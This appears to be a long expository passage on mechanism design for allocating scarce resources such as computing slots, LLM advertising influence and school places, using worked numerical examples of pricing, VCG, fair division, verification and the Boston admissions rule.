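Suppose a cluster has 10 hours per person, and the average person would use 13 if they were free. Half the users need 2 hours more than average and half need 2 fewer, so a ration of 10 leaves everyone 2 hours from their ideal share, a squared error of 4. A price has to reduce average use by 3 hours. If a dollar matters three times as much to the poorer half ($\lambda$ = 1.5 against 0.5), the poor cut back by 4.5 hours and the rich by 1.5. Everyone is then 1.5 hours from the ideal, a squared error of 2.25, so the price does better than the ration. If supply drops to 8 hours, the price has to reduce average use by 5 hours. The poor then give up 7.5 hours and the rich 2.5, and the squared error rises to 6.25, while the ration's stays at 4. In this model, prices do worse as the good becomes scarcer.

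Weitzman also gives a version that an operator could check against data, in which the price does better if more than half of the variation in demand remains among people with the same income. His model assumes that need and income are unrelated, and it ignores the money the price raises. He warns that what happens to this money "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) studies buyers and sellers who privately know both what an object is worth to them and what a dollar is worth to them. The best rule depends on where the inequality lies. If one side of the market is much poorer than the other, the planner should charge buyers more than sellers receive and give the difference to the poorer side. If the inequality is among the buyers or among the sellers, price controls can be best even though they cause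 rationing.

Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, reduces the question to a single condition. Willingness to pay, $r$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $\lambda(r)$ be the average social value of a dollar to people whose willingness to pay is $r$, scaled so that it averages 1 over everybody. The planner returns all revenue to the population in equal shares. After allowing for the effect on what everyone pays, the social value of serving a person at $r$ is

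$$V(r)=\int_r^1\lambda(\tau)\,d\tau+2r-1,\qquad V'(r)=2-\lambda(r).$$

If $\lambda(r)$ never exceeds 2, then $V$ never falls as $r$ rises, so the planner does best by serving the people who would pay most, and a single price does that. If people at some level of willingness to pay count for more than twice the average, $V$ falls over that range. For some supply costs, the planner then does better by offering a guaranteed place at a high price and a chance of a place at a low price. The people who would pay most choose the guarantee, and their payments let the planner make the other option cheaper.

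Even a single price can be far from cost. Suppose $\lambda(r)=2(1-r)$, so that a dollar counts double for those who would pay least and not at all for those who would pay most, and suppose a unit costs 0.25 to supply. Dworczak's formula for the optimal price is

$$p^*=c+\big(1-\Lambda(p^*)\big)(1-p^*),$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\Lambda(p^*)$ is the average weight of the people who buy. Here that average is $1-p^*$, which gives $p^*=\sqrt{c}=0.5$. A planner who cares a great deal about the poor should charge twice the cost and hand out the profit as cash.

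Most systems that share out hospital beds or computing time can't send cash to the people they turn away. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) covers this case. The planner sees a label for each person, such as an income bracket, and can learn willingness to pay by charging. It can't learn more by asking, because if it promised better terms to people who expect hard times, everyone would claim to expect them. Suppose the planner values a dollar held by one labelled group more than a dollar of revenue, everyone in that group wants the good, and the planner can't give cash to that group alone. It should then give the lowest-quality units free, with rationing, to those in the group who would pay least. Others in the group can buy better units, often below the market price.

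Akbarpour and colleagues expect market prices to be best in many and perhaps most settings, for example when companies compete for a public resource or when willingness to pay mostly reflects taste. On the cluster, this suggests auctioning slots among companies and reserving some free slots for students. S's protection then depends on how hard it is for R to pass as a student.

In 1976, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved a theorem supporting the argument that governments should leave markets alone and address inequality through the income tax, for people who differ only in how much they can earn. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, let people differ in taste as well and find that the conclusion then needs three assumptions: demand for the good does not depend on income, the planner does not care about differences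 in taste, and taste and earning ability are statistically independent. If any of these fails, some intervention in the market can help, such as a subsidy on small purchases with a tax on large ones. Health care fits these assumptions poorly, because demand for it reflects need as well as income. Users may also be able to buy more elsewhere, which leaves the planner in control of only part of the market, a case that *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) studies.

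### Where the guarantee breaks

Even among people of equal wealth, the proof holds only for a person who acts alone, uses one account, has enough money to pay, and faces an allocator that finds the true maximum.

A user can get around these payments by reporting under false names. Suppose a lab needs both slots for one long job. It would pay 10 for the pair and nothing for a single slot, while R would pay 8 for the pair. If both are honest, the lab gets the slots and pays 8. But suppose R opens two accounts, one asking only for the day slot and the other only for the night slot, and each reports a value of 10. Together they beat the lab by 20 to 10. Neither account owes anything, because the total reported value going to everyone else is 10 with or without it. R gets both slots free, although the lab valued them more.

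A different payment formula wouldn't help. When the second account reports 10, any rule that picks the highest total must give the first account its slot for any report above zero. If the rule charged the first account more than zero, that account could report less and still win, so the rule wouldn't be strategy-proof. The trick works here because the lab needs the slots as a package. If it valued each slot separately at 5, each of R's accounts would pay 5, and R would lose 2 overall. People do open extra accounts when they benefit from them, as the duplicate registrations in the US work-visa lottery show.

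Two separate users can do the same thing by colluding. Suppose R would pay 4 for the day slot, Q would pay 4 for the night slot, and the lab would again pay 10 for both. If everyone reports honestly, the lab wins both slots, because its 10 exceeds their combined 8. If R and Q agree to report 10 each, they win and pay nothing. R can't do this alone. If R reports 10 and Q honestly reports 4, they still win, but R owes 6 for a slot worth 4, while Q still pays nothing. R therefore has to trust Q, which is easier between firms that deal with each other every week than between strangers. A single owner of two accounts doesn't have this problem.

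**Budget limits.** A student has 10 dollars in the bank but would pay 50 for a slot if payment could wait until after graduation. A company would pay 20. If both report honestly, the student wins and owes 20, which the student doesn't have. The student's best report is therefore 10, so the company wins and the slot produces 20 in value. Selling the slot for 10 to the winner of a coin toss between them would produce 35 on average. Akbarpour and colleagues cite work by Yeon-Koo Che, Ian Gale and Jinwoo Kim in which budget limits can justify such non-market methods even for a planner who cares only about efficiency.

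Finding the allocation with the highest total can take far too long when there are many users and slots, so real systems use approximations. Suppose an allocator goes through the reports from largest to smallest and grants each request that still fits. The lab reports a value of 10 for both slots together, R reports 9 for the day slot and S reports 9 for the night slot. The lab gets both slots, for a total of 10, although giving them to R and S would have produced 18. If R reports 11 instead, R gets the day slot, the lab's request no longer fits and S gets the night slot. Under the VCG formula R pays only 1 (the lab's 10 minus S's 9) for a slot it values at 9, so it gains 8 by lying.

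This lie raises total welfare because the payment formula ties R's gain to the total. If the others are honest, R can gain only by steering the shortcut to a better allocation. But to do that, R has to know the shortcut and roughly what the others have reported, and be able to simulate the result, so the gains go to users with information and computing power. Once several such users steer at the same time, the allocator is adding up reports that no longer describe anybody's needs.

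There are two standard fixes. One is to choose a short list of possible allocations before anyone reports and then search the whole list, which is VCG run exactly on a smaller problem. The other is to keep the shortcut but charge each winner the lowest report that would still have won, known as the *critical value*. This works because, with the shortcut above, a user never loses a slot by reporting a higher value. R has no reason to lie, since winning by lying would mean paying 10 for a slot worth 9. Reports are then honest, but the allocation is still worth 10 instead of 18. Current AI allocators use versions of both fixes.

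### Learned allocators that charge

Dehghan and colleagues built a neural network that accepts or refuses computing jobs, and their system charges each accepted job its critical value, the lowest value at which the network would accept it. The system finds this price without using the value the owner reported. The network's structure guarantees that a higher reported value never turns an acceptance into a refusal, and that a longer duration or a larger demand never turns a refusal into an acceptance. If the price is 5 and the job is worth 4, an owner who claims 9 gets the job accepted but loses 1. An owner who understates the job's length pays for a slot in which the job can't finish, while overstating the length can raise the price but never lower it.

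This holds for any weights the network may learn, but it can fail without the built-in structure. When Dehghan and colleagues audited an unconstrained network at its most exploitable point in training, owners had a profitable lie in 43% of the situations tested. The figure was 29% for a network that respected only the ordering of values.

Their guarantee is the strongest among the learned systems here, but it assumes that owners get value only from a complete job, that the operator sees when each job really arrives, and that each owner deals with the system once. The theorem does not cover an owner who splits a job between two accounts or comes back every day.

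The payments are also large. On the simulated stream where the neural rule achieved 97.8% of the welfare bound, they came to more than 94% of that welfare. A simpler linear rule achieved 93.8% of the bound, and its payments came to only about a third of the welfare. Users therefore keep less than 6% of the bound under the neural rule and more than 60% under the linear one. That may not matter if the operator spends the revenue on the users, but otherwise they are much better off under the linear rule.

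Repeated use needs a different design. Many online allocators keep an internal price for scarcity and adjust it after every round. In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) show that users can shift later prices by inflating or withholding demand now. In their simulations of 1,000 rounds, users who learned by trial and error came to misreport. To counter this, Dai and colleagues add VCG-style payments, freeze the internal price for stretches of rounds so that users wait longer to benefit from a lie, and make some allocations at random.

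They prove that the simpler version of this mechanism has an equilibrium in which misreports are at most of order $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, except in roughly $T^{2/3}$ rounds per user. With a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that means errors of at most about 0.01 outside about 10,000 exceptional rounds per user. A more elaborate version loses about as little welfare as the best possible method would with honest users. The result assumes that each user's values are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that users care less about later rounds than about the present. Because it concerns an equilibrium, it doesn't guarantee, as the VCG proof does, that truthful reporting is best when other users behave unexpectedly.

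Many people can't put a number on what they need. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask them to compare options instead. Their example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their heating or cooling. Each household answers $K$ questions such as "would you prefer this adjustment or that one?", an algorithm estimates its costs from the answers, and the VCG formula runs on the estimates. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, the same rate as in the median method for labelers. In simulations with 1,000 questions, the tested lies gained at most 0.03, against 0.22 when the grid paid households their estimated costs.

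This works only if each household's cost is a weighted sum of features the planner already knows. Honest answers must also follow a standard model of noisy choice, in which people pick the better option more reliably when the difference is bigger, and the planner must know how noisy their choices are. A thousand questions is also a lot to ask of a household. The method also favours wealthy households, because the grid minimises discomfort measured in dollars. A poor family that would accept a cold evening for 2 dollars will be cold before a rich one that wants 20, even if both suffer equally.

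### Auctions over what a language model writes

Advertisers are the natural bidders when the scarce resource is influence over an AI system's answer. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each advertiser supplies a bid and a language model that writes its preferred text. The system writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simpler version, it draws each token from an average of the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids. In a demonstration with an airline and a resort in Hawaii, as the airline's share of the bids fell from 1 to 0, the text went from advertising only the airline, to advertising both together, to advertising only the resort.

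A higher bid is guaranteed to move the next token's probabilities closer to what the advertiser wants, which allows a counterpart of the second-price auction. The guarantee assumes that advertisers submit their true models. Suppose the airline wants the next word to be "Fly" with probability 0.8, the resort wants 0.2, and the airline has three quarters of the bids. The mixture gives 0.65. If the airline instead submits a model that gives "Fly" probability 1, the mixture gives 0.80, which is what the airline wanted. Voters can exaggerate in the same way when a group sets a percentage by averaging its members' votes.

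Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, criticise the token auction for this weakness and for guaranteeing nothing about the finished text. An advertiser could pay for most of a sentence and then see a "not" appear in it. In their alternative, a model writes several complete candidate answers, and advertisers report how much each one is worth to them. The mechanism then picks one at random, with higher odds for answers that have a higher total value and stay closer to what an ordinary chatbot would say. These odds are the best possible for those candidates, and each advertiser's expected gain equals what their participation adds to the total. This is VCG applied to a short list, so honest reports are best however few candidates there are.

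The short list is the weak spot, because the system writes its candidates from descriptions that the advertisers supply. It uses these descriptions because ordinary models rarely mention brands unprompted. In tests with 50 queries, 4 candidates written this way came closer to the ideal distribution than 20 written without the descriptions. But the theorem takes the candidates as given and doesn't cover what an advertiser might gain by writing a slanted description. Soumalias and colleagues say the descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, but enforcing that would again require checking reports.

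Newer auctions make other compromises. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model to balance advertisers' value against users' experience, but satisfies the incentive conditions only approximately. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) works with a limited computing budget, which brings back the problem of approximate optimisation. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) runs a separate auction for each segment of text and makes honest bidding the best strategy within a segment, which is a weaker guarantee for an advertiser who cares about the whole answer.

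*Token-Level Advertising* (2026) lets advertisers report how valuable each possible next token would be, and proves that truthful reporting is their best strategy if the reports must be consistent from one token to the next. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) uses predicted clicks to derive payments that make truthful bidding optimal, provided that higher bids bring more predicted clicks. It warns that they may not when bids push a model to make an advertisement ever more prominent.

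The chatbot's user doesn't bid in any of these auctions. The operator decides how much the user's interests count, and an advertiser with more money can pull the answer further from those interests without misreporting anything.

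## Truthful allocation without money

A charge that keeps users honest also lets the richer user win the day slot without lying. Some allocators can't reasonably charge. Teams inside one company have no money of their own to bid, and a government that builds a hospital for a poor area would defeat the purpose by selling it to the highest bidder. These allocators have to discourage false claims in some other way, and every known way sacrifices something, such as goods, effort or accuracy.

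### Withholding part of the goods

Suppose R and S can split the two slots by the hour, so that half a slot is worth half as much. R's true values are again (6, 4) and S's are (7, 3). The division with the highest Nash product gives S five-sixths of the day slot and R everything else, for benefits of 5 to R and 5.83 to S. Economists call this division *proportionally fair*, meaning that in any move away from it, the total percentage losses are at least as large as the total percentage gains.

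R can do better by lying. If R reports (6.9, 3.1), R appears to want the day slot almost as much as S does, so R's share of it grows from 17% to 28% and R's true benefit rises from 5 to 5.65.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, remove this gain by throwing some of the goods away. Their *partial allocation mechanism* works out the proportionally fair division $A^*$, and then lets user $i$ keep only a fraction of the share it gives them:

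$$f_i=\frac{\prod_{j\neq i}\hat u_j(A^*)}{\prod_{j\neq i}\hat u_j(A^*_{-i})}.$$

Here $A^*_{-i}$ is the proportionally fair division without user $i$. The more a user's presence reduces what the others get, the less that user keeps. If R is honest, S gets 5.83 and would have had 10 alone, so R keeps 58% of a share worth 5, which is 2.92. If R lies, S gets 5.07 and R keeps 51% of a share worth 5.65, which is 2.87, so lying no longer benefits R.

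The proof is the VCG argument with multiplication in place of addition. R's final benefit is R's true benefit from the chosen allocation times the others' reported benefits, divided by a number that R can't influence. The allocator maximises that product if R is honest, so R can't gain by misreporting.

Every user is guaranteed at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of their proportionally fair benefit, however many users there are. With two users, the guarantee is 50%. Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful rule can guarantee all $n$ users more than a fraction $(n+1)/2n$ of that benefit, which is three-quarters for two users and approaches a half as the number of users grows.

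The mechanism can waste so much that everyone would be better off with an equal split, which is also strategy-proof because it ignores the reports. In the example, each user ends up with 2.92 but would have received 5 from half of each slot. The worst case is a single good that everybody wants. With many users, the mechanism throws away about 63% of it and divides the rest equally. The mechanism makes sense when tastes differ. If ten teams each want a different machine, the proportionally fair division gives each team its own, and nobody's presence hurts anybody, so nothing goes to waste. An equal split would leave each team with a tenth of what it wants.

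For goods in heavy demand, Cole and colleagues offer a second mechanism that wastes much less. Their main example is Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. If demand for every good is high enough to use up the entire budgets of at least ten users, the mechanism guarantees each user more than 90% of their proportionally fair benefit.

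Neither mechanism uses money, so a rich user has no direct advantage, but a user can still gain by registering extra accounts. When two users share one good under partial allocation, each keeps a quarter of it. If one of them registers twice, that user's two accounts together keep 30% and the honest user's share drops to 15%. Partial allocation also can't identify who needs the good most. The designer can give some users more weight, but these weights, like the one on R's dollars, can't come from the users' own reports.

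### Sharing several computing resources

A job on a computing cluster usually needs processors and memory in a fixed ratio, so an allocation rule can get truthful reports from users with much less waste. The standard rule, *dominant resource fairness*, which Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, discards nothing that any user could use.

Suppose A's jobs would use all of the cluster's processors and half its memory, and B's would use 60% of the processors and all of the memory. A user's *dominant resource* is the one they need the largest fraction of, so A's is processors and B's is memory. The rule raises both users' shares of their dominant resources at the same speed until something runs out. Here the processors run out first, when each user has five-eighths of their dominant resource.

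A cannot gain by lying. If lying helped, A would have more processors and more memory than before. A user's share of their dominant resource always equals the common share, so the common share would have risen, and B would have more of everything too. Any resource that ran out before would now exceed its capacity, which is impossible. The rule also gives every user at least as much as an equal split would, and nobody prefers another user's bundle to their own.

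Such rules produce a lower total benefit. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) compares them with a planner who maximises the sum of benefits while still respecting those two fairness conditions. For A and B, that planner would choose benefits of 4/7 and 5/7, for a total of 1.29 instead of 1.25. But A can gain by claiming to need 60% of the memory instead of half. The two users' reported needs are then mirror images, so the planner gives each a benefit of 5/8. This raises A's true benefit from 0.57 to 0.63 and leaves some of A's memory idle.

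With two resources, an allocation rule can remove the incentive to misreport with little loss. Lou and Luo designed a strategy-proof rule for $n$ users under which the best fair total is never more than $1+1/n$ times the total achieved, so with ten users the best fair total is at most 10% higher. No rule with the same properties can bring that factor below $1+1/(9n+6)$. The loss can be much larger with $m\ge 3$ resources. Any strategy-proof rule that guarantees each user the value of an equal split can then, in the worst case, achieve only $1/m$ of the best fair total, even if it uses lotteries. A cluster that shares processors, memory and bandwidth could therefore lose two-thirds of that total, although Lou and Luo's proof relies on specially constructed cases and doesn't show how often real workloads come close to this loss.

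The sum here adds up the fraction of the cluster's capacity that each user can use. Dominant resource fairness does not account for urgency, so a hospital's urgent job counts the same as a student's casual experiment.

### Credits that nobody can buy

An allocator that wants to know how urgent a job is can hand out an artificial currency, like the one American food banks use to bid for donated food. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser set out the theory in 1979. In their *pseudo-market*, everyone gets the same budget to spend on chances of receiving each object, and the allocator looks for prices at which the chances people buy for each object add up to one.

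In the cluster with day, evening and night slots, R and S both value the slots at (9, 1, 0) and T values them at (6, 4, 0). If each has a budget of 1, one set of market-clearing prices is 2 for the day, 1 for the evening and 0 for the night. T buys the evening slot, while R and S each buy a 50% chance of the day slot and otherwise get the night slot. A rule that uses only rankings can't find this trade, and by Zhou's theorem an even-handed rule that always finds such trades can't be strategy-proof.

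Cole and colleagues point out that when goods are divisible, the proportionally fair division is the outcome of a market in which everybody has the same budget. R's earlier lie therefore works here too, by changing prices. The night slot costs 0.80 when R is honest. If R reports (6.9, 3.1) instead, demand for it appears lower and its price falls to 0.62, which leaves R with more to spend on the day slot.

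R can move the price because R is the only buyer of night hours. If we add a second pair of users just like R and S, along with a second day slot and a second night slot, R's best lie gains 0.07 when everyone else is honest, compared with as much as 0.71 before. With a third pair, no lie gains anything.

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish made this into a general test. They call a rule *strategy-proof in the large* if, for a user who knows only how preferences are spread across the population, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. Pseudo-markets pass this test, but the two-slot rule fails because it adds up reported points. If a thousand people compete for five hundred day slots and most of them want the day more than R does, R still gains 2 points by reporting (10, 0). A large population protects a rule from misreporting if the price depends on everybody else's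 reports, but not if users' own reports set their priority.

The test assumes that each user is small, which is false for a large organisation. Suppose one company owns all three R-type accounts in the market with three pairs. If all three report (6.9, 3.1), the price of the night slots drops to 0.62 again and each account gets 5.65, as R did when alone with S. The protection depends on the number of independent decision-makers, which an operator can't determine from a list of accounts.

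Credits can also carry over from one period to the next, so that users who give up resources now have a claim on them later. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, start with a case in which the usual rule seems unfair. Three departments each contribute one machine to a pool. Two of them want two machines in every round, and the third wants none for two rounds and then six. The usual rule divides the machines in each round as evenly as demand allows, ignoring past rounds. It is strategy-proof, but over the three rounds it gives the first two departments 4 machine-rounds each and the third 1. Under Zahedi and Freeman's alternative, LendRecoup, a department gains one credit for each machine it lends and loses one for each machine it borrows, and credits give it priority in later rounds. In this case each department gets 3 machine-rounds.

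But a department can now lend a machine it needs in order to earn credit. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no strategy-proof rule can treat departments alike, leave no wanted machine idle and honour credits in this way. In their counterexample, a user who needs one machine in the first round claims to need none. The user loses 1 at first but gets half a machine more in the second round and a whole machine more in the fifth because of the credit, so the total rises from 4 to 4.5. Under LendRecoup, a lie never benefits the user within the same round, so only users who can predict future demand can gain by lying, and large users with good forecasting are the most likely to manage it.

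Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 users over 500 rounds, using demand recorded on a Google cluster. No user did worse under LendRecoup than they would have with only their own machines, but about 36% did worse under two other rules that prioritize users who have received little so far. The simulation treated the recorded demand as true, so it tested the rule's fairness but not its resistance to misreporting.

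### Paying with effort

Queues, long forms and compulsory interviews also make people spend time and effort on their claims, and nobody else receives what they spend. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) works out when this is worthwhile. Its examples come from computer systems, which can delay a user's traffic or require the user's machine to solve a puzzle first.

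Suppose two people want one slot, worth $v_1$ to one and a smaller $v_2$ to the other. If the slot goes to whoever will exert more effort, the first person wins after exerting effort worth $v_2$, as in a second-price auction, and the net benefit is $v_1-v_2$. A coin toss requires no effort and yields $(v_1+v_2)/2$ on average, so the effort test does better only if $v_1$ is more than three times $v_2$. If the values are 9 and 4, the net benefit is 5 with the effort test and 6.5 on average with the coin toss, even though the effort test always gives the slot to the person who values it more.

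Averaged over many such cases, which rule does better depends on how much the neediest people stand out. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the coin toss yields 5 on average and the effort test 3.3. If nine people in ten value the slot at 1 and the tenth values it at 100, the coin toss yields 10.9 and the test 17.8. Hartline and Roughgarden express the general condition using the *hazard rate*, which is how likely a person whose value is at least $v$ is to have a value barely above $v$. If this rate rises with $v$, very high values are rare, and a plain lottery is the best rule. If it falls, the best rule is to give the slots to the people who value them most and make them spend the effort. If it rises over some values and falls over others, the allocator can set a single level of effort and draw at random among those who meet it. With the right level, this achieves at least half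 of what the best rule of this kind would.

When users burn effort instead of paying money, the loss relative to a system that collects money and puts it to good use grows at most with the logarithm of the number of users. If users neither pay nor burn effort, the loss can grow in proportion to their number. Hartline and Roughgarden see this as a point in favor of using effort, but they assume that the allocator knows how much a given delay or puzzle burdens each user. This is a demanding assumption when one user has a thousand idle processors and another has a single old laptop.

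### Evidence that users can inflate

Effort spent on an application usually goes into making it look better. In Li and Qiu's model, each applicant has a true merit $\theta$ and shows the allocator a score $s$. A score at or below the truth costs nothing, and every point above it costs $\eta$:

$$\text{cost}=\eta\cdot\max(s-\theta,\,0).$$

The award is worth 1 to everyone. The allocator wants it to go to people with high merit and wants applicants not to waste effort.

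Suppose applicants' merits are evenly spread and there are just enough places for everyone with a merit of 60 or more. A place is worth 1 to each applicant, and inflating a reported merit by one point uses resources worth 0.1. A pass mark of 60 would admit too many people, because someone with a merit of 55 would use resources worth 0.5 to get a place worth 1. The pass mark has to rise to 70, where people below 60 no longer gain by inflating. The right people get the places, but everyone between 60 and 70 has to inflate to 70, and an applicant with a merit of 60 uses resources worth as much as the place.

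Suppose the allocator replaces the pass mark with a lottery. An applicant at 55 has no chance of a place, an applicant at 65 is certain of one, and the probability rises by ten percentage points for each point in between. An extra point of inflation adds 0.1 to the expected benefit and costs 0.1, so nobody gains by inflating. The lottery gives out as many places as the pass mark did.

| True merit | Net benefit with a pass mark | Net benefit with the lottery |
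|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 62 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 65 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 |

The change leaves no applicant worse off. Its drawback is that some places go to people with merits between 55 and 60 instead of those with merits between 60 and 65.

Li and Qiu prove that the best rule divides the range of merit into intervals of up to three kinds. In a *no-tension* interval, a strict ranking by score would raise an applicant's chances by less than $\eta$ per point, so the allocator can rank strictly and nobody inflates. Elsewhere, strict ranking would reward inflation. The allocator can then create a *no-effort* interval by adding enough randomness that an applicant's chances rise by exactly $\eta$ per point, as they do between 55 and 65, or an *efficient* interval by keeping the strict ranking and accepting that people will inflate. Reducing inflation without stopping it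 is never best.

In the example, an allocator that puts more weight on merit than on avoiding wasted effort would hold a smaller lottery. The odds could rise from zero at 56.8 to 40% at 60.8, and everyone above 60.8 would be certain of a place. Applicants between 60.8 and 66.8 would then all inflate to 66.8. They would still be better off than under the pass mark, where they had to reach 70.

Randomness is useful even when thousands compete for one prize. As the number of applicants grows, the best rule approaches a contest that the top score wins, and the band of merit near the top that needs a lottery shrinks towards nothing. But the strongest applicant often falls within that band, and without the lottery would spend a great deal on inflating their score. Li and Qiu show that a pure contest stays worse than the best rule by a margin that doesn't vanish, however many people apply.

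Everyone in this model faces the same $\eta$, and Li and Qiu leave open whether lotteries are still best when applicants differ. They may not be, because an applicant who can add a point for 0.05 gains 0.05 on each added point in the lottery above.

### Checking claims

The allocator can also check claims. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers an allocator with one object, such as a grant or a new hospital, and several claimants. Each claimant knows how much good the object would do in their hands, and the allocator can pay for a check that always reveals the truth. Always checking the highest claim would keep everyone honest, because a liar with the highest claim would be caught, but it wastes money when the highest claim is modest.

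The best rule picks one claimant in advance as the *favoured agent* and sets a threshold. If every other claim, minus the cost of checking it, falls below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the object without a check. Otherwise the allocator checks the claim that is highest after subtracting the cost, and that claimant gets the object if the claim is true. Nobody gains by lying. An ordinary claimant below the threshold who exaggerates will at most trigger a check and fail it. The favoured agent gets the object whatever it claims when the other claims are low, and has to pass a check to get it when one of them is high.

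The threshold is $t^*-c$, where $c$ is the cost of checking the favoured agent and $t^*$ solves

$$\mathbb{E}[t]=\mathbb{E}[\max(t,t^*)]-c.$$

The left side is the value of giving the object to the favoured agent without checking, and the right side is the value of checking when the best alternative is worth exactly the threshold.

Suppose there are two claimants, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each check subtracts $c=0.08$ from the allocator's payoff. Then $t^*=\sqrt{2c}=0.4$, so the favoured agent gets the object unchecked whenever the other claimant reports less than 0.4. The allocator's average payoff is 0.61, net of checks. It would get 0.59 by always checking the higher claim, 0.5 by tossing a coin and 0.67 if it knew the true values without checking. If AI tools reduced the loss from each check to 0.02, the average payoff would rise to 0.65.

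Ben-Porath and colleagues show that, other things being equal, an allocator should favour the agent who is most expensive to check, because it checks the favoured agent least often. If checking one hospital costs 0.08 and checking another costs 0.18, the allocator should favour the second. The model treats these costs as fixed, but in practice an organisation with many subsidiaries and complicated accounts can make itself expensive to audit, and this rule would reward it for doing so. The advantage can be very small, though. In one of their examples, the favoured agent receives the object only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the other claimant is cheap to check and nearly always above the threshold.

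An allocator can often check claims only after making the award, when a liar may already have spent part of it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models an allocator who discovers a winner's lie but can impose only a limited penalty. With few claimants, the best rule gives the prize to whoever makes the highest claim, but sets a minimum and maximum claim. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

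The shortlist includes some people below the threshold to give everyone with a weak case a reason to be honest. Suppose the penalty takes back 80% of the prize's value. Someone with a weak case who lies to get on the shortlist still keeps 20% if they win, so telling the truth must give them at least a fifth of a strong claimant's chance of winning. The allocator can arrange this by shortlisting one in five of the people who admit to a weak case. If the penalty takes back only half, it has to shortlist half of them, and with no penalty the rule becomes a lottery among everyone who applied.

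## Models in which some users have better information, more compute or cheaper lies

Most of the models behind these rules assume that claimants differ only in need. Other models give some claimants an advantage and show who loses as a result. The best-studied ones come from school admissions, where the advantage is knowing how the rule works.

### Two ways to assign school places

From 1999 to 2005, Boston's public schools assigned more than 75,000 pupils using a rule that economists call the *Boston mechanism*, or immediate acceptance. Each family ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order for pupils, based on things like distance from home and siblings already at the school. In the first round, every pupil applies to their first choice. Each school fills its seats from these applicants in order of priority, and its decisions are final. Rejected pupils then apply to their second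 choice, which may already be full, and so on.

Under *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, schools hold their applicants only provisionally. If a pupil with higher priority applies in a later round, a full school takes the newcomer and releases the pupil with the lowest priority, who then applies to the next school on their list.

Suppose three pupils want places at three schools with one seat each, and have these true preferences:

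| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Lake | Hill | Mill |
| Ben | Lake | Mill | Hill |
| Cara | Hill | Lake | Mill |

Hill gives priority to Ben, then Anna, then Cara. Lake gives priority to Cara, then Ben, then Anna. Mill never has more than one applicant here, so its order doesn't matter.

If everyone is honest under the Boston rule, Ben gets Lake, Cara gets Hill, and Anna gets Mill, her last choice. Anna can do better by ranking Hill first, because she has higher priority than Cara there. Cara then applies to Lake, where she has the highest priority, but Ben already has the seat, so she gets Mill.

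Under deferred acceptance with honest lists, Lake first holds Ben and rejects Anna. Anna applies to Hill, which drops Cara for her. Cara applies to Lake, which drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to Mill. All three get their second choice. Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Alvin Roth, proved in the early 1980s that pupils can never gain by misreporting under this rule. A pupil loses nothing by trying for a favourite school first, because after a rejection they compete for the next school on the same terms as if they had applied there first.

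### How sincere pupils lose their priority

The three pupils come from *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008), where Anna and Ben are sophisticated and Cara is sincere. An assignment is *stable* if no pupil would rather be at a school that has a free seat or has admitted somebody with lower priority. The paper's main theorem is that when the sophisticated pupils all respond as well as they can to one another, the Boston rule produces exactly the assignments that would be stable if schools had different priorities. These altered priorities put a sincere pupil behind every sophisticated pupil at each school the sincere pupil doesn't rank first, so Cara drops from first place at Lake to last.

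Pathak and Sönmez also prove that sophisticated pupils do at least as well in their best equilibrium under the Boston rule as under deferred acceptance. Ben gets his first choice instead of his second, Cara ends up worse off as a result, and Anna gets the same school either way. If somebody told Cara to put Lake first, she would get Ben's seat. In general, pupils who are already sophisticated never gain when a sincere pupil becomes sophisticated. That may be why the leader of a Boston parents' group opposed the change to deferred acceptance in 2005. The group had about 180 members and met regularly to discuss how to fill in the form.

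The theorem about the best equilibrium could mislead if the Boston rule had many very different equilibria, but in simulations with Boston's own data, the choice of equilibrium affected on average fewer than one of about 3,000 pupils. Sincere pupils don't always lose under the rule, because one who ranks a school first can take a seat from another sincere pupil who has higher priority but ranked it second.

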